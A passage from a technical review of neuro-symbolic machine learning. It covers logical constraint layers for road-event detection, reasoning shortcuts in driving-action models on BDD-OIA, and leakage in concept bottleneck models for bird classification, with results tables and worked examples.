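The weight α was 1, 10 or 100, and the truth values came from product, Gödel or Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic. To guarantee that the final output followed the rules, a solver, which is a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a set of logical rules, ran after the detector. It looked for the permitted combination that required the least change to the detector's output.

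The table below shows RCGRU's results. Accuracy is frame mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector's scores rank correct detections above incorrect ones. A box counts as correctly placed if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half the area the two cover together.

| Version of RCGRU | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | At least 92% |
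| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Solver, fewest label changes | 30.56 | None |
| Solver, weighted changes | 30.78 | None |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted solver | 31.81 | None |

The penalty produced nearly all the gain in accuracy but hardly reduced violations of the logical rules. The solver eliminated those violations with almost no effect on accuracy.

Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate, by 0.16 to 0.40 points. When a detector outputs both red and green, removing either label is a single change, so the solver may keep the less plausible one. The weighted version penalizes a change more heavily if the detector is usually good at predicting that label and confident about it in this case. With these weights, accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 0.18 points.

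For each of the six detectors, some combination of penalty and weighted solver beat the version without rules, by 0.19 to 1.38 points, but no single penalty helped all six. The Gödel penalty with the solver lowered RCGRU's score to 29.83, and the Łukasiewicz penalty with the solver lowered the score of another detector, SlowFast, from 28.79 to 28.56. The paper also reports the best weight and threshold for each version, which tends to favor versions with more settings to try. The rules probably improved detection somewhat, but the evidence for compliance is much stronger.

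Finding the nearest permitted combination is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but the solver took about a millisecond at most on ROAD-R.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

A solver that runs after the network cannot influence what the network learns. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore built the guarantee into the network's final layer and trained the whole model with it in place. The layer calculates

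p(labels | input) = q(labels | input) × c(input, labels) / Z(input)

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to a combination of labels before applying the rules, c is 1 if the rules permit the combination and 0 if they don't, and Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations. The traffic-light calculation is a special case in which the labels are independent under q.

Semantic probabilistic layers can also represent correlations between labels. If a light is equally likely to be red or green, independent scores of 0.5 give "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.25 each. A mixture of two models, one certain of red and the other certain of green, gives those two outcomes zero probability. Ahmed and colleagues use such mixtures and more elaborate structures for q.

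Like DeepProbLog, the layer avoids adding up the combinations one by one. It represents q and c as circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications that share intermediate results. If the two circuits divide the labels in compatible ways, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Circuits with 1,000 and 10,000 connections would require on the order of ten million operations per input.

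The main risk is that the rule circuit becomes too large, since for some sets of rules its size grows exponentially with the number of labels. Ahmed and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation because it puts learned weights directly into the rule circuit instead of multiplying by a second circuit. They did not use this version for their pathfinding task on maps from the game *Warcraft II*, because the rule circuit was too large. Finding the most probable combination of labels can also take a lot of computation, so they used a faster approximation that always selects a permitted combination, though it may not be the most probable one.

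In the Warcraft task, a network receives a 12 × 12 terrain map and must mark the lowest-weight path between opposite corners. A smaller task is to find the shortest path on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. The table gives the percentage of paths that were exactly right and the percentage that were valid, meaning they satisfied the rules for a path.

| Method | 4 × 4 grid: exact | 4 × 4 grid: valid | Warcraft: exact | Warcraft: valid |
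|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 5.6 | 7.0 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 | 100 | 78.2 | 100 |

Semantic loss made valid paths more than ten times as common on the small grid but had little effect on the Warcraft maps. A practical drawback of penalties is that an engineer has to measure how well one works for each task. On ROAD-R, a penalty hardly reduced violations.

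The layer gave many more correct answers, but it made the remaining errors harder to detect. When the Warcraft network without rules produced a valid path, the path was exactly right about 97% of the time (55.0 out of 56.9), so a simple validity check would have caught nearly all its errors. With the layer, 21.8% of paths are wrong, and the check catches none of them because every path is valid. Ahmed and colleagues report that the wrong paths have almost as low a total cost as the right ones, so the errors do little harm in this task. A driving system that labels a red light green also produces a valid output, but the consequences of that error are much worse.

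Per-cell accuracy on the Warcraft maps fell slightly, from 97.7% without rules to 96.3% with the layer. A network that scores each cell separately can mark the likely cells without connecting them. The layer must output a complete route, so when the route is wrong, many cells are wrong at once.

### CCN+

Another way to enforce rules is to adjust the scores directly, without calculating a probability for each combination. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) introduced a model that does this, CCN(h), and reported that on 16 datasets it outperformed standard classifiers with corrections added afterwards. But according to the ROAD-R paper, CCN(h) accepts only rules that contain at least one positive label. It therefore cannot accept ROAD-R's 214 exclusions, such as "a light is not both red and green", which contain no positive labels.

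*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to all of propositional logic. Its output layer applies inference rules to the network's scores until the scores comply, and an adapted training loss takes this layer into account. Such a layer could leave the red score at 0.6 and cap the green score at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so that only red passes the threshold. If it fixed the green score first, it would keep green at 0.55 and cap red at 0.45, and the output would be "green" even though red originally had the higher score. Correcting one score at a time takes little compute, but it may not produce the most probable permitted answer.

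Giunchiglia and colleagues tested CCN+ on 19 datasets, including one for autonomous driving, and reported that it outperformed the same networks without rules and the best existing models. Later tests by another group were less favourable.

### Do rules raise accuracy?

In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks in which they could vary the number of rules and the amount of training data. They compared a plain network with CCN+, an exact solver that makes the fewest possible changes to the network's output, and a sequential model. The sequential model received no rules, but it predicted the outputs one at a time, taking earlier ones into account, so it could learn from the data which combinations occur.

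The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to the plain network, and how often the two methods without a guarantee of compliance broke a rule. A prediction counts as correct only if every output is right.

| Rules per output | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
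| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The standard errors for CCN+ are 0.8 to 1.3 points, so none of its differences here is clearly distinguishable from zero. In a separate comparison with two rules per output, CCN+ gained 0.8 points with 80 training examples and lost 1.3 points with 16,000. The solver's gain shrank from 5.3 to 1.7 points over the same range. Rules seem to help most when data are scarce, as they did in digit addition.

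Under this measure of accuracy, the solver could hardly have done worse than the plain network. Every correct answer in these tasks satisfies the rules, so a prediction that breaks one is already wrong, and changing it cannot lower accuracy. On ROAD-R, where the same policy of making the fewest changes reduced accuracy, the measure scores each label separately. If the solver removes a correct "red" to resolve a contradiction with "green", it loses credit the detector would have received.

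The success of the sequential model suggests that some of the benefit credited to rules comes from modelling how outputs depend on each other. This may also be true of semantic probabilistic layers, which introduce correlations and rules at the same time. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the layer's lead over penalty methods on the smaller tasks to its greater ability to represent such dependencies. However, the sequential model is not guaranteed to follow the rules. Its violation rates were measured on data produced in the same way as its training data, so they are weak evidence of how it handles unusual inputs. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver to it.

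Real rule sets may behave differently from these artificial ones. ROAD-R has about six rules per label, more than any task in the table, but most of them simply forbid two labels from occurring together.

Buleshnyi and colleagues also tested the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, a layer for numerical outputs that has to compile its rules in advance. The layer increased the average error, and compilation ran out of time on tasks with more than two rules per output. The exact solver handled all of these tasks and reduced the error. Building rules into a network therefore does not always take less computation than running a solver on each prediction.

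### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds even in snow, in glare or on an unfamiliar street, which is an advantage over a penalty or a sequential model. But the network may recognise much less in heavy snow, and the layer will still turn its poor scores into a permitted combination.

Labels can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. A detector that labels a red light "green" breaks no rule, as long as it doesn't also label it "red". The rules permit almost five million combinations of labels for any box, and only one matches the annotations. The best version of RCGRU never broke a rule, but its accuracy was only 31.81 out of 100.

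In ROAD-R, the guarantee also applies to only one box at a time. Detecting a road event involves finding the boxes, labelling them and linking them across frames, and the rules govern only the labelling. If the detector fails to draw a box around a pedestrian, there are no labels to check. A light labelled red, then green, then red again in three consecutive frames complies with the rules in each frame. Preventing such errors would require rules about several boxes or about time, and those rules would still be useful only if the detector found the boxes.

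### Wrong and missing rules

The guarantee's value also depends on how accurate the rules are. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote an initial set by hand, removed rules that followed from others, and kept only those that every annotation in the dataset satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. Drivers especially need to know about those pedestrians, but a detector forced to obey the rule could not report them.

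The same procedure removed some rules that are true. Nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, but a few mistaken annotations gave boxes both labels, so this rule is not among the 243. A detector that satisfies all 243 rules may still output this contradiction. Some rules also hold only in certain places. In some countries, a traffic light can show green and amber together.

Recent work applies the same methods to larger bodies of knowledge. An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a field and the relations between them, written as statements called axioms. Lazzari and colleagues (2026) compile a whole ontology into a probabilistic circuit, so that a classifier trained on annotated labels cannot violate any of the ontology's axioms. A larger rule set excludes more classification errors but is more likely to contain a mistaken rule.

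Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, which describes that work, propose a softer use of axioms. They study models trained without annotated concepts, but the arithmetic is the same for annotated labels. Instead of setting the probability of a rule-breaking combination to zero, they multiply it by

exp(−β × total weight of the broken rules)

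and then rescale. The number β controls how strongly the rules count, and as it grows, the soft rules approach hard ones.

Suppose someone forgets about amber and adds the rule that every traffic light is red or green. For an amber light, the network correctly gives both "red" and "green" a score of 0.02. Hard rules forbid the correct answer, "neither", so the layer assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "red only" and "green only". With soft rules and β × weight = 2, the layer multiplies the probability of "neither" by about 0.14, which still leaves it at about 0.77 after rescaling.

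Song and Hoehndorf prove a general version of this. If mistakes in the axioms change the total penalty for any combination by at most ε, the log-probability that the ontology assigns to any combination changes by at most 2βε. Hard rules have no such limit, because one wrong axiom can assign zero probability to something that happens. Training on examples of it then provides no gradient to correct the network.

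Soft rules give up the guarantee in return. With the same β × weight of 2, the detector with scores of 0.6 and 0.55 gives "red and green" a probability of about 0.06 instead of zero. Song and Hoehndorf therefore keep a rule hard when the way the data arise makes it certain, such as the rule that a handwritten digit has exactly one value, and make experts' traffic rules soft. This division seems sensible for road events too, although someone still has to decide which rules have no exceptions.

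## Deciding whether a car should stop

On ROAD-R, annotators had marked every label that the rules mention. The rules for choosing a driving action instead link actions to the reasons for them, and engineers can train a predictor on the actions alone. The main dataset for this task, BDD-OIA, also includes annotated reasons, so researchers can check whether a red light was present when a model predicted it as the reason for stopping.

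### The BDD-OIA dataset

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a set of complicated driving scenes taken from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos. It contains 22,924 five-second clips, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Images average 8.0 pedestrians, against 1.2 in BDD100K. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons applied. Three reasons support moving forward, such as a green light. Six support stopping: a red light, a traffic sign, and four kinds of obstacle (car, person, rider or other). The other twelve concern turns. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable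 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Xu and colleagues give a practical argument for recording the reasons for a model's decisions. Only a few things should make a car stop at an intersection, so a car that drives through when it should have stopped must have missed either the pedestrians or the traffic light. An investigator could tell which by reading the model's concepts, provided those concepts are grounded correctly.

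Xu and colleagues wanted the annotated reasons to include only objects that should change what the car does, so "person" means a person in the car's way, not someone on the pavement.

The annotations are also noisy. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that removing duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations left only 11,300 images, about half the dataset. Some published counts also look wrong. "Person" appears as a reason 163 times and "rider" 5,255 times, which is hard to believe for city scenes full of pedestrians.

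### Tracing one decision

For the earlier dashcam image, with a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the simplified stop rule gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. The trace consists of these concept probabilities, the rule and the result, and anyone reading it would conclude that the car stopped for a red light.

With 21 concepts and many rules, it is harder to pick out by eye which concept is responsible for a prediction. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues mention gradient-based attribution and formal explanations as two kinds of technique for tracing a prediction back to its concepts.

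**Gradient-based attribution** measures how sensitive the decision is to each concept. Write r for the probability of a red light and p for that of a pedestrian. Then

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)

and the gradient is 1 − p = 0.8 for the red light and 1 − r = 0.1 for the pedestrian. The green light has a gradient of zero because the rule ignores it. These numbers correctly point to the red light, but plain gradients can mislead. If the model is certain of both a red light and a pedestrian, both gradients are zero, since removing a little confidence from one concept changes nothing while the other still forces a stop. Someone who relied on the gradients would conclude that neither concept mattered.

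A method called integrated gradients avoids this. It starts from a baseline, for example r = 0 and p = 0, raises both probabilities steadily to their actual values, and adds up what each contributes along the way. Here the shares are

red light: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2/2) = 0.81

pedestrian: 0.2 × (1 − 0.9/2) = 0.11

and they sum to 0.92, the full chance of stopping. When both concepts are certain, each gets half. The shares depend on the baseline, so they describe the decision relative to a starting point that someone chose.

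A formal explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other concepts take. Finding one starts with rounding each concept to yes or no, which here gives red light = yes, pedestrian = no and green light = no. The value red light = yes is enough to explain "stop", because all four combinations of the other two concepts lead to the same decision. A "go" decision needs two values, red light = no and pedestrian = no. If the model detects both a red light and a pedestrian, either one is enough to explain "stop". There are then two single-concept explanations, and a system that displays only one leaves out a true reason for stopping.

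A formal explanation is stronger than an attribution score because it is a proof about the rule. It can show that no change in the model's predictions for pedestrians or green lights would have reversed this decision. But it rounds the probabilities, so a red light at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. Attribution scores keep the probabilities but don't prove what would happen if several concepts changed at once.

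Both calculations start from the value of the output called "red light". Neither can certify what in the image produced that value.

### The right action for a false reason

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road where there is no traffic light. A correct model might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "red light" 0.2. A model that mistakenly responds to pedestrians with its red-light output might give "red light" 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The formula for P(stop) treats the two concepts identically, so both models stop with probability 0.92. Both also have the same training loss of −ln 0.92, about 0.08, so training on actions does not favor the correct model.

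For the confused model, integrated gradients attribute 0.81 of the decision to the red light, and the smallest sufficient set is "red light: yes". Both results describe the model's calculation correctly, but someone who reads them will believe that the car stopped for a red light, although there was none.

The confidence score does not help the reader either. In an ideal case, a model that cannot tell the two concepts apart would be unsure about both. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, report that existing predictors instead tend to settle on one reading, often a wrong one, with high confidence. The stop rule shows why. A model that gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5 stops with a probability of only 0.75, and its loss rises to about 0.29. Training therefore penalises this kind of doubt, even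 when doubt would be appropriate. (Methods that restore it belong with the other remedies for wrongly learned concepts.)

An engineer could catch the confusion by tracing the attribution further back, from the "red light" output to the pixels. If the highlighted region contained a person, the mistake would be obvious. This is an advantage of named concepts, because an ordinary network has no "red light" output to investigate. But someone has to look at the images, and the highlighted region has to be clear enough to interpret.

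The counting formula from digit addition also gives the number of shortcuts here, meaning mappings that get concepts wrong without changing any action. With two yes-or-no concepts, three combinations lead to "stop" (red light only, pedestrian only, both) and one leads to "go" (neither). If the training data contain all four, an unrestricted extractor can map each "stop" combination to any of the three, but must map "neither" to itself. That allows 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. Adding the green light, which the rule ignores, makes six combinations for "stop" and two for "go", which raises the number of shortcuts to 6⁶ × 2² − 1 = 186,623.

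In digit addition, the shortcuts disappeared when each concept depended only on its own part of the input. The stop rule would also leave no shortcuts if "red light" could respond only to real red lights and "pedestrian" only to real pedestrians. But the two digits are separate images, while pedestrians and traffic lights can appear anywhere in the same image. To give each concept its own part of that image, the engineer would first need something that finds the pedestrians, which is most of what the extractor was supposed to learn.

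### What models learned on BDD-OIA

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the full task, with four actions and all 21 concepts. They chose it over semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks because only DeepProbLog guaranteed compliance with the rules. A pretrained object detector, which other researchers had adapted to driving images, converted each frame into 2,048 numbers. A smaller network used these numbers to estimate concept probabilities, and the rules turned those into actions.

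Under the rules, for example, a car cannot both stop and move forward, and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. The first rule could conflict with the data. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) explains that the labels mark every possible action, and gives the example of a frame where the car can either move forward or slow down. DeepProbLog could never predict that pair under these rules. The conflict is probably rare in practice, because almost every clip seems to have exactly one of the two labels. Xu and colleagues count 12,491 clips for moving forward and 10,432 for stopping, a total of 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips.

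For an unrestricted extractor and complete data, Marconato and colleagues count about 10⁹⁰³ concept mappings that keep every action correct. They find 280 combinations of concepts that lead to "stop", which contribute a factor of 280²⁸⁰, and multiply this by the factors for the other actions.

The table shows average F1 scores on the test images over ten training runs. The entropy penalty is an extra training term that discourages the model from using only a few concepts.

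| Model | Trained on annotated concepts? | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | No | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, entropy penalty | No | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, concept supervision | Yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, both | Yes | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned first, rules added afterwards | Yes | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | Yes | 70.8 | 62.1 |

CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, learns the 21 named concepts together with some unnamed ones. A layer with learned weights combines them all to predict actions, and the model has no hand-written rules.

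Without concept supervision, DeepProbLog chose actions about as well as CBM-AUC but was much worse at identifying the reasons for them. Across runs, its action score had a standard deviation of 0.1 and its concept score had a standard deviation of 6.2, so runs that chose actions almost equally well differed considerably in what their concepts responded to. This is direct evidence, on real images, that correct actions do not determine which concepts a model learns.

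Shortcuts don't account for the whole gap between 39.4 and 100. With the same image features and full concept supervision, the score reached only about 60, so about 40 points must have other causes, such as rare concepts, difficult images and bad annotations. Leaving out concept supervision lowered the score by about 21 points. The theory of reasoning shortcuts also concerns models that fit the labels as well as possible, and an action score of 71.4 is far from perfect, so some of the wrong concepts may be ordinary mistakes that also led to wrong actions.

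Marconato and colleagues also compared the predicted and annotated concept combinations on the training images. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination whatever the annotated one was. A model that does this for stopping gives the same explanation for every stop, whether the cause was a red light, a cyclist or a stop sign. Renaming the outputs cannot fix this, because the explanation adds no information beyond the action itself.

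Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light. Their measurements support the general claim that the learned concepts were poor, and a model that explained every stop the same way would make this mistake or its reverse. However, the average over 21 concepts does not show how often the mistake occurred.

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The annotations for left turns may partly explain this trade-off. Under the rules, a left turn needs at least one reason that permits it, such as a left-turn lane or a green light for turning, and no reason against it. Marconato and colleagues found many images where the action label allowed a left turn but the annotators had marked none of the permitting reasons. The counts by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this, since more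 than 5,000 clips allow a left turn or a move to the left lane, but the three permitting reasons appear only 1,404 times in total. A model that reproduced the concept annotations perfectly would get the action wrong on such images. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to answer "no" to the permitting reasons, and concept supervision did not fix the left turns.

Engineers who judge models by their actions would choose badly here. The version of DeepProbLog with the highest action score, 72.1, has a concept score of 48.1, and every version with better concepts scores lower on actions. Marconato and colleagues chose their training settings mainly by action score, as is common in the field. Anyone who needs truthful explanations has to measure the concepts separately and may have to accept slightly worse actions.

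### The ambulance

As long as the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, confusing them affects only the explanation. Marconato and colleagues use an autonomous ambulance to show what happens when the rule changes. The ambulance reuses the ordinary car's concept extractor, with an added rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

Suppose the ambulance is responding to an emergency and a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The confused extractor again gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. Under the emergency rule, only the pedestrian matters, so the probability of "go" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This decision is still valid given the predicted concepts, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. With a correct extractor that gives "pedestrian" 0.9, the probability of "go" would be 0.1.

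This is a thought experiment. Marconato and colleagues presented it as an illustration in 2023 and did not test it, and the survey introduces it with the word "imagine". It shows that a model can make perfect stopping decisions in the first task and still make a lethal error in the second. It provides no evidence of how often trained models would make that error.

In the small version of the task, 15 of the 26 shortcuts would be dangerous, because they turn at least one scene with a pedestrian into "red light only" and the ambulance would drive at someone. Another eight always detect the pedestrian but also report one when there is only a red light, so the ambulance would wait at an empty crossing. The remaining three only mix up "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which makes no difference to either vehicle. As in digit addition, these counts do not show which mappings training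 finds.

The collapse that Marconato and colleagues measured suggests how the danger could arise in practice. A model might give the same concepts for every stop. If those concepts include a pedestrian, the ambulance will wait at every red light, even in an emergency, and if they don't, it will ignore every pedestrian. The engineers could not tell from the car's record of correct stops which of these the ambulance would do.

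### Faithful to the model, true of the scene

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is the one that produced the model's decision, and true if that reason was present in the scene. The confused car's explanation is faithful but false. The network that Xu and colleagues built for BDD-OIA can give explanations that are true but unfaithful.

Their network is not a neuro-symbolic predictor. It predicts actions and reasons side by side from the same image features, and training minimises

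action loss + λ × reason loss

where λ sets how much the reasons count. Because annotators supplied the reasons, the network has an incentive to name what is actually in the scene. Xu and colleagues report that learning the reasons also made its actions more accurate. But the actions do not pass through the reasons. The network could correctly report a red light while its decision to stop came from something else, such as the brake lights of the car ahead.

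Whether a displayed reason is faithful thus depends on how the model computes its action, and whether the reason is true depends largely on what the concepts were trained on.

| Model | Does the action follow from the displayed reasons? | Did annotations teach the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Network by Xu and colleagues | Not necessarily | Yes |
| DeepProbLog, actions only | Yes | No |
| DeepProbLog, concept supervision | Yes | Yes |
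| Semantic loss, actions only | Not necessarily | No |

When Marconato and colleagues tested semantic loss on digits, their version used an extra neural layer to convert the concept outputs into the label, and that layer could depart from the rule. Displaying the predicted concepts next to the written rule would therefore show a derivation that the model had not carried out.

DeepProbLog with concept supervision has the best design of the four, but its concept score is 60.5, so it still often displays false reasons. Annotations make those reasons more likely to be true but do not guarantee it, whereas DeepProbLog's structure ensures that its decisions follow from the reasons it displays. Advocates are right that neuro-symbolic decisions can be traced to concepts, but only in this narrower sense. The trace is still useful because it lets a person find otherwise hidden errors by comparing the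 displayed reasons with the video.

An engineer can check whether an explanation is faithful using only the model, by setting "red light" to zero, running the inference layer again and seeing whether the car still stops. Checking whether the explanation is true requires people to look at carefully chosen scenes. If pedestrians caused 2% of stops, a random sample of 60 stops would have a 30% chance of including none caused by pedestrians, and a model that labelled every pedestrian a red light could pass the inspection. Reviewers would do better to choose images with pedestrians and no red light, where a false "red light" explanation is easy to see.

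## Identifying birds from named attributes

Traffic rules are short enough to write by hand, but rules for telling 200 species of bird apart by their wings, beaks and bellies would be much longer, so the models in this case learn them from labelled photographs. They still predict named concepts first and derive the label from those concepts, but they use learned weights instead of hand-written rules. Researchers have also tested models of this kind with people, which gives some evidence of how much a traceable decision helps the person using it.

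### Attributes first, species second

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which the model chooses a label using only a layer of named concepts. One of the paper's two test cases was CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes in each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape, and Koh and colleagues kept the 112 that are typical of at least ten species. A pretrained image network estimates the attributes. The inference layer then scores each species by multiplying every attribute's value by a learned weight and adding the results.

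Suppose a model has to distinguish only two species, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, and has learned this score:

score = 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm-coloured chest) − 0.5

A positive score means Savannah. If the network detects stripes and no warm colour, the score is 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% chance of a Savannah sparrow. If it misses the stripes, the score is −0.5 and the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who notices the stripes can change that attribute to "yes", which changes the prediction to Savannah. Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention.

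They trained the two stages in three ways. An independent model learns the weights from the annotated attributes, a sequential model learns them from the attributes that a finished extractor predicts, and a joint model learns both stages together by minimising

species loss + λ × attribute loss

where λ sets how much the attributes count. On CUB, λ was 0.01.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
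|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as competitive with the ordinary network. That is fair for the joint model, but the other two make over a third more errors than the ordinary network. The lowest error rate, 16.2%, came from a network that learned the attributes as a side task and did not have to use them to choose the species.

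An attribute error of 3.4% is also less impressive than it sounds. A typical bird has only about a tenth of the 112 attributes, so a model that predicted every attribute to be absent would be wrong about 10% of the time. At 3.4%, the model still gets an average of nearly four attributes wrong per photograph.

The labels used as correct answers are a bigger problem for grounding. The crowdworkers who supplied them were not bird experts and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", every crow counts as having black wings. A bird photographed from behind can therefore count as having a striped breast even though its breast is hidden. A network could achieve a low error by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes, so the low error is weak evidence that its "striped breast" output responds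 to stripes.

The attribute bottleneck did make the model more reliable when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of scene in training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint model 48.2%, which is still high. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared in several types of scene during training, which made the background a poor clue to it.

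### Correcting attributes by hand

Koh and colleagues tested how much corrections could help by simulating an expert who never makes mistakes. On CUB, the simulated expert corrected attributes in groups, such as all those for wing colour, and only for visible parts of the bird. The independent model's species error fell substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected in random order. The joint model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve. In the other test case, grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

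The joint model probably failed because its inference layer works with raw scores that have no fixed maximum. Koh and colleagues therefore had to choose a number to represent a correction to "yes", and they chose one near the top of the range seen in training. When they trained a joint model that used probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

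Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these early results were optimistic. The simulated expert's answers also came from the majority vote for the species, so enough of them would nearly identify the species. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar weakness, using models that classify an image from a written caption. Adding one typical concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the classes that the model most often got wrong, but only someone who already knows the class can pick that concept.

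*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out that people lose focus when they have to give the same feedback repeatedly, and proposes a memory that stores corrections and applies them to similar cases. When researchers replaced the simulated expert with real people, the benefits were smaller and less consistent, as the user studies at the end of this section show.

### Leakage

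The joint model made fewer species errors than the other two bottleneck models, although it predicted attributes hardly more accurately. One possible reason is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two species have black wings, but one is glossier, and the network gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for the glossy species and 0.85 for the other. The inference layer can learn that a score above 0.9 favours the glossy species. The model then displays "black wings" as a reason in both cases, though it told them apart by their gloss.

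Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that concept scores contain more information than the concepts. They attributed this to joint training, which rewards the extractor for passing on anything that helps to predict the label, and suggested training the extractor without the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and found that the scores still contained extra information, a problem known as leakage.

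Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. They trained the concept extractor first, without reference to the task, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the extractor's two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

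This works because a probability reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score preserves part of the image's position among all the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "4" score closely followed the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked information in the same way, and leaked more as their number grew.

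*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information that soft concepts (probabilities) give about the label once the hard concepts (plain yes or no) are known:

leakage = H(label | hard concepts) − H(label | hard and soft concepts)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the odd-or-even experiment, the correct hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores removed at least 0.11 bits of it.

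Leakage can be much larger when an important concept is missing from the list. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that says whether at least two of them are true. They trained a joint model with only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, which happens half the time, the third decides the label, so a model using only the two concepts could do no better than chance in these cases. Such a model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, would be 0.875. The joint model's AUC was 0.999. Its scores for the two concepts had also encoded the missing one, so anyone reading its explanation would conclude that two concepts determined a label that depended on three.

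### Attempts to stop leakage

The most direct remedy is to give the inference layer only hard, yes-or-no concepts, so that it can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.85. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the images than one might expect, at least for simple images such as digits. Many yes-or-no answers together can still identify an image's position. The inference layer can also use errors. If a network wrongly predicts a red belly for only one species, the layer can learn to recognise that species by the mistake.

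They also tested two other remedies. They gave the model with a missing concept an extra, unnamed output to absorb it, but that output did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes picked up information about the named ones. In a third kind of model, training removed the correlations between concepts, but each concept could still be predicted from the others' outputs, because quantities can depend on each other without being correlated. In both experiments, the inference layer misrepresented which concepts mattered most.

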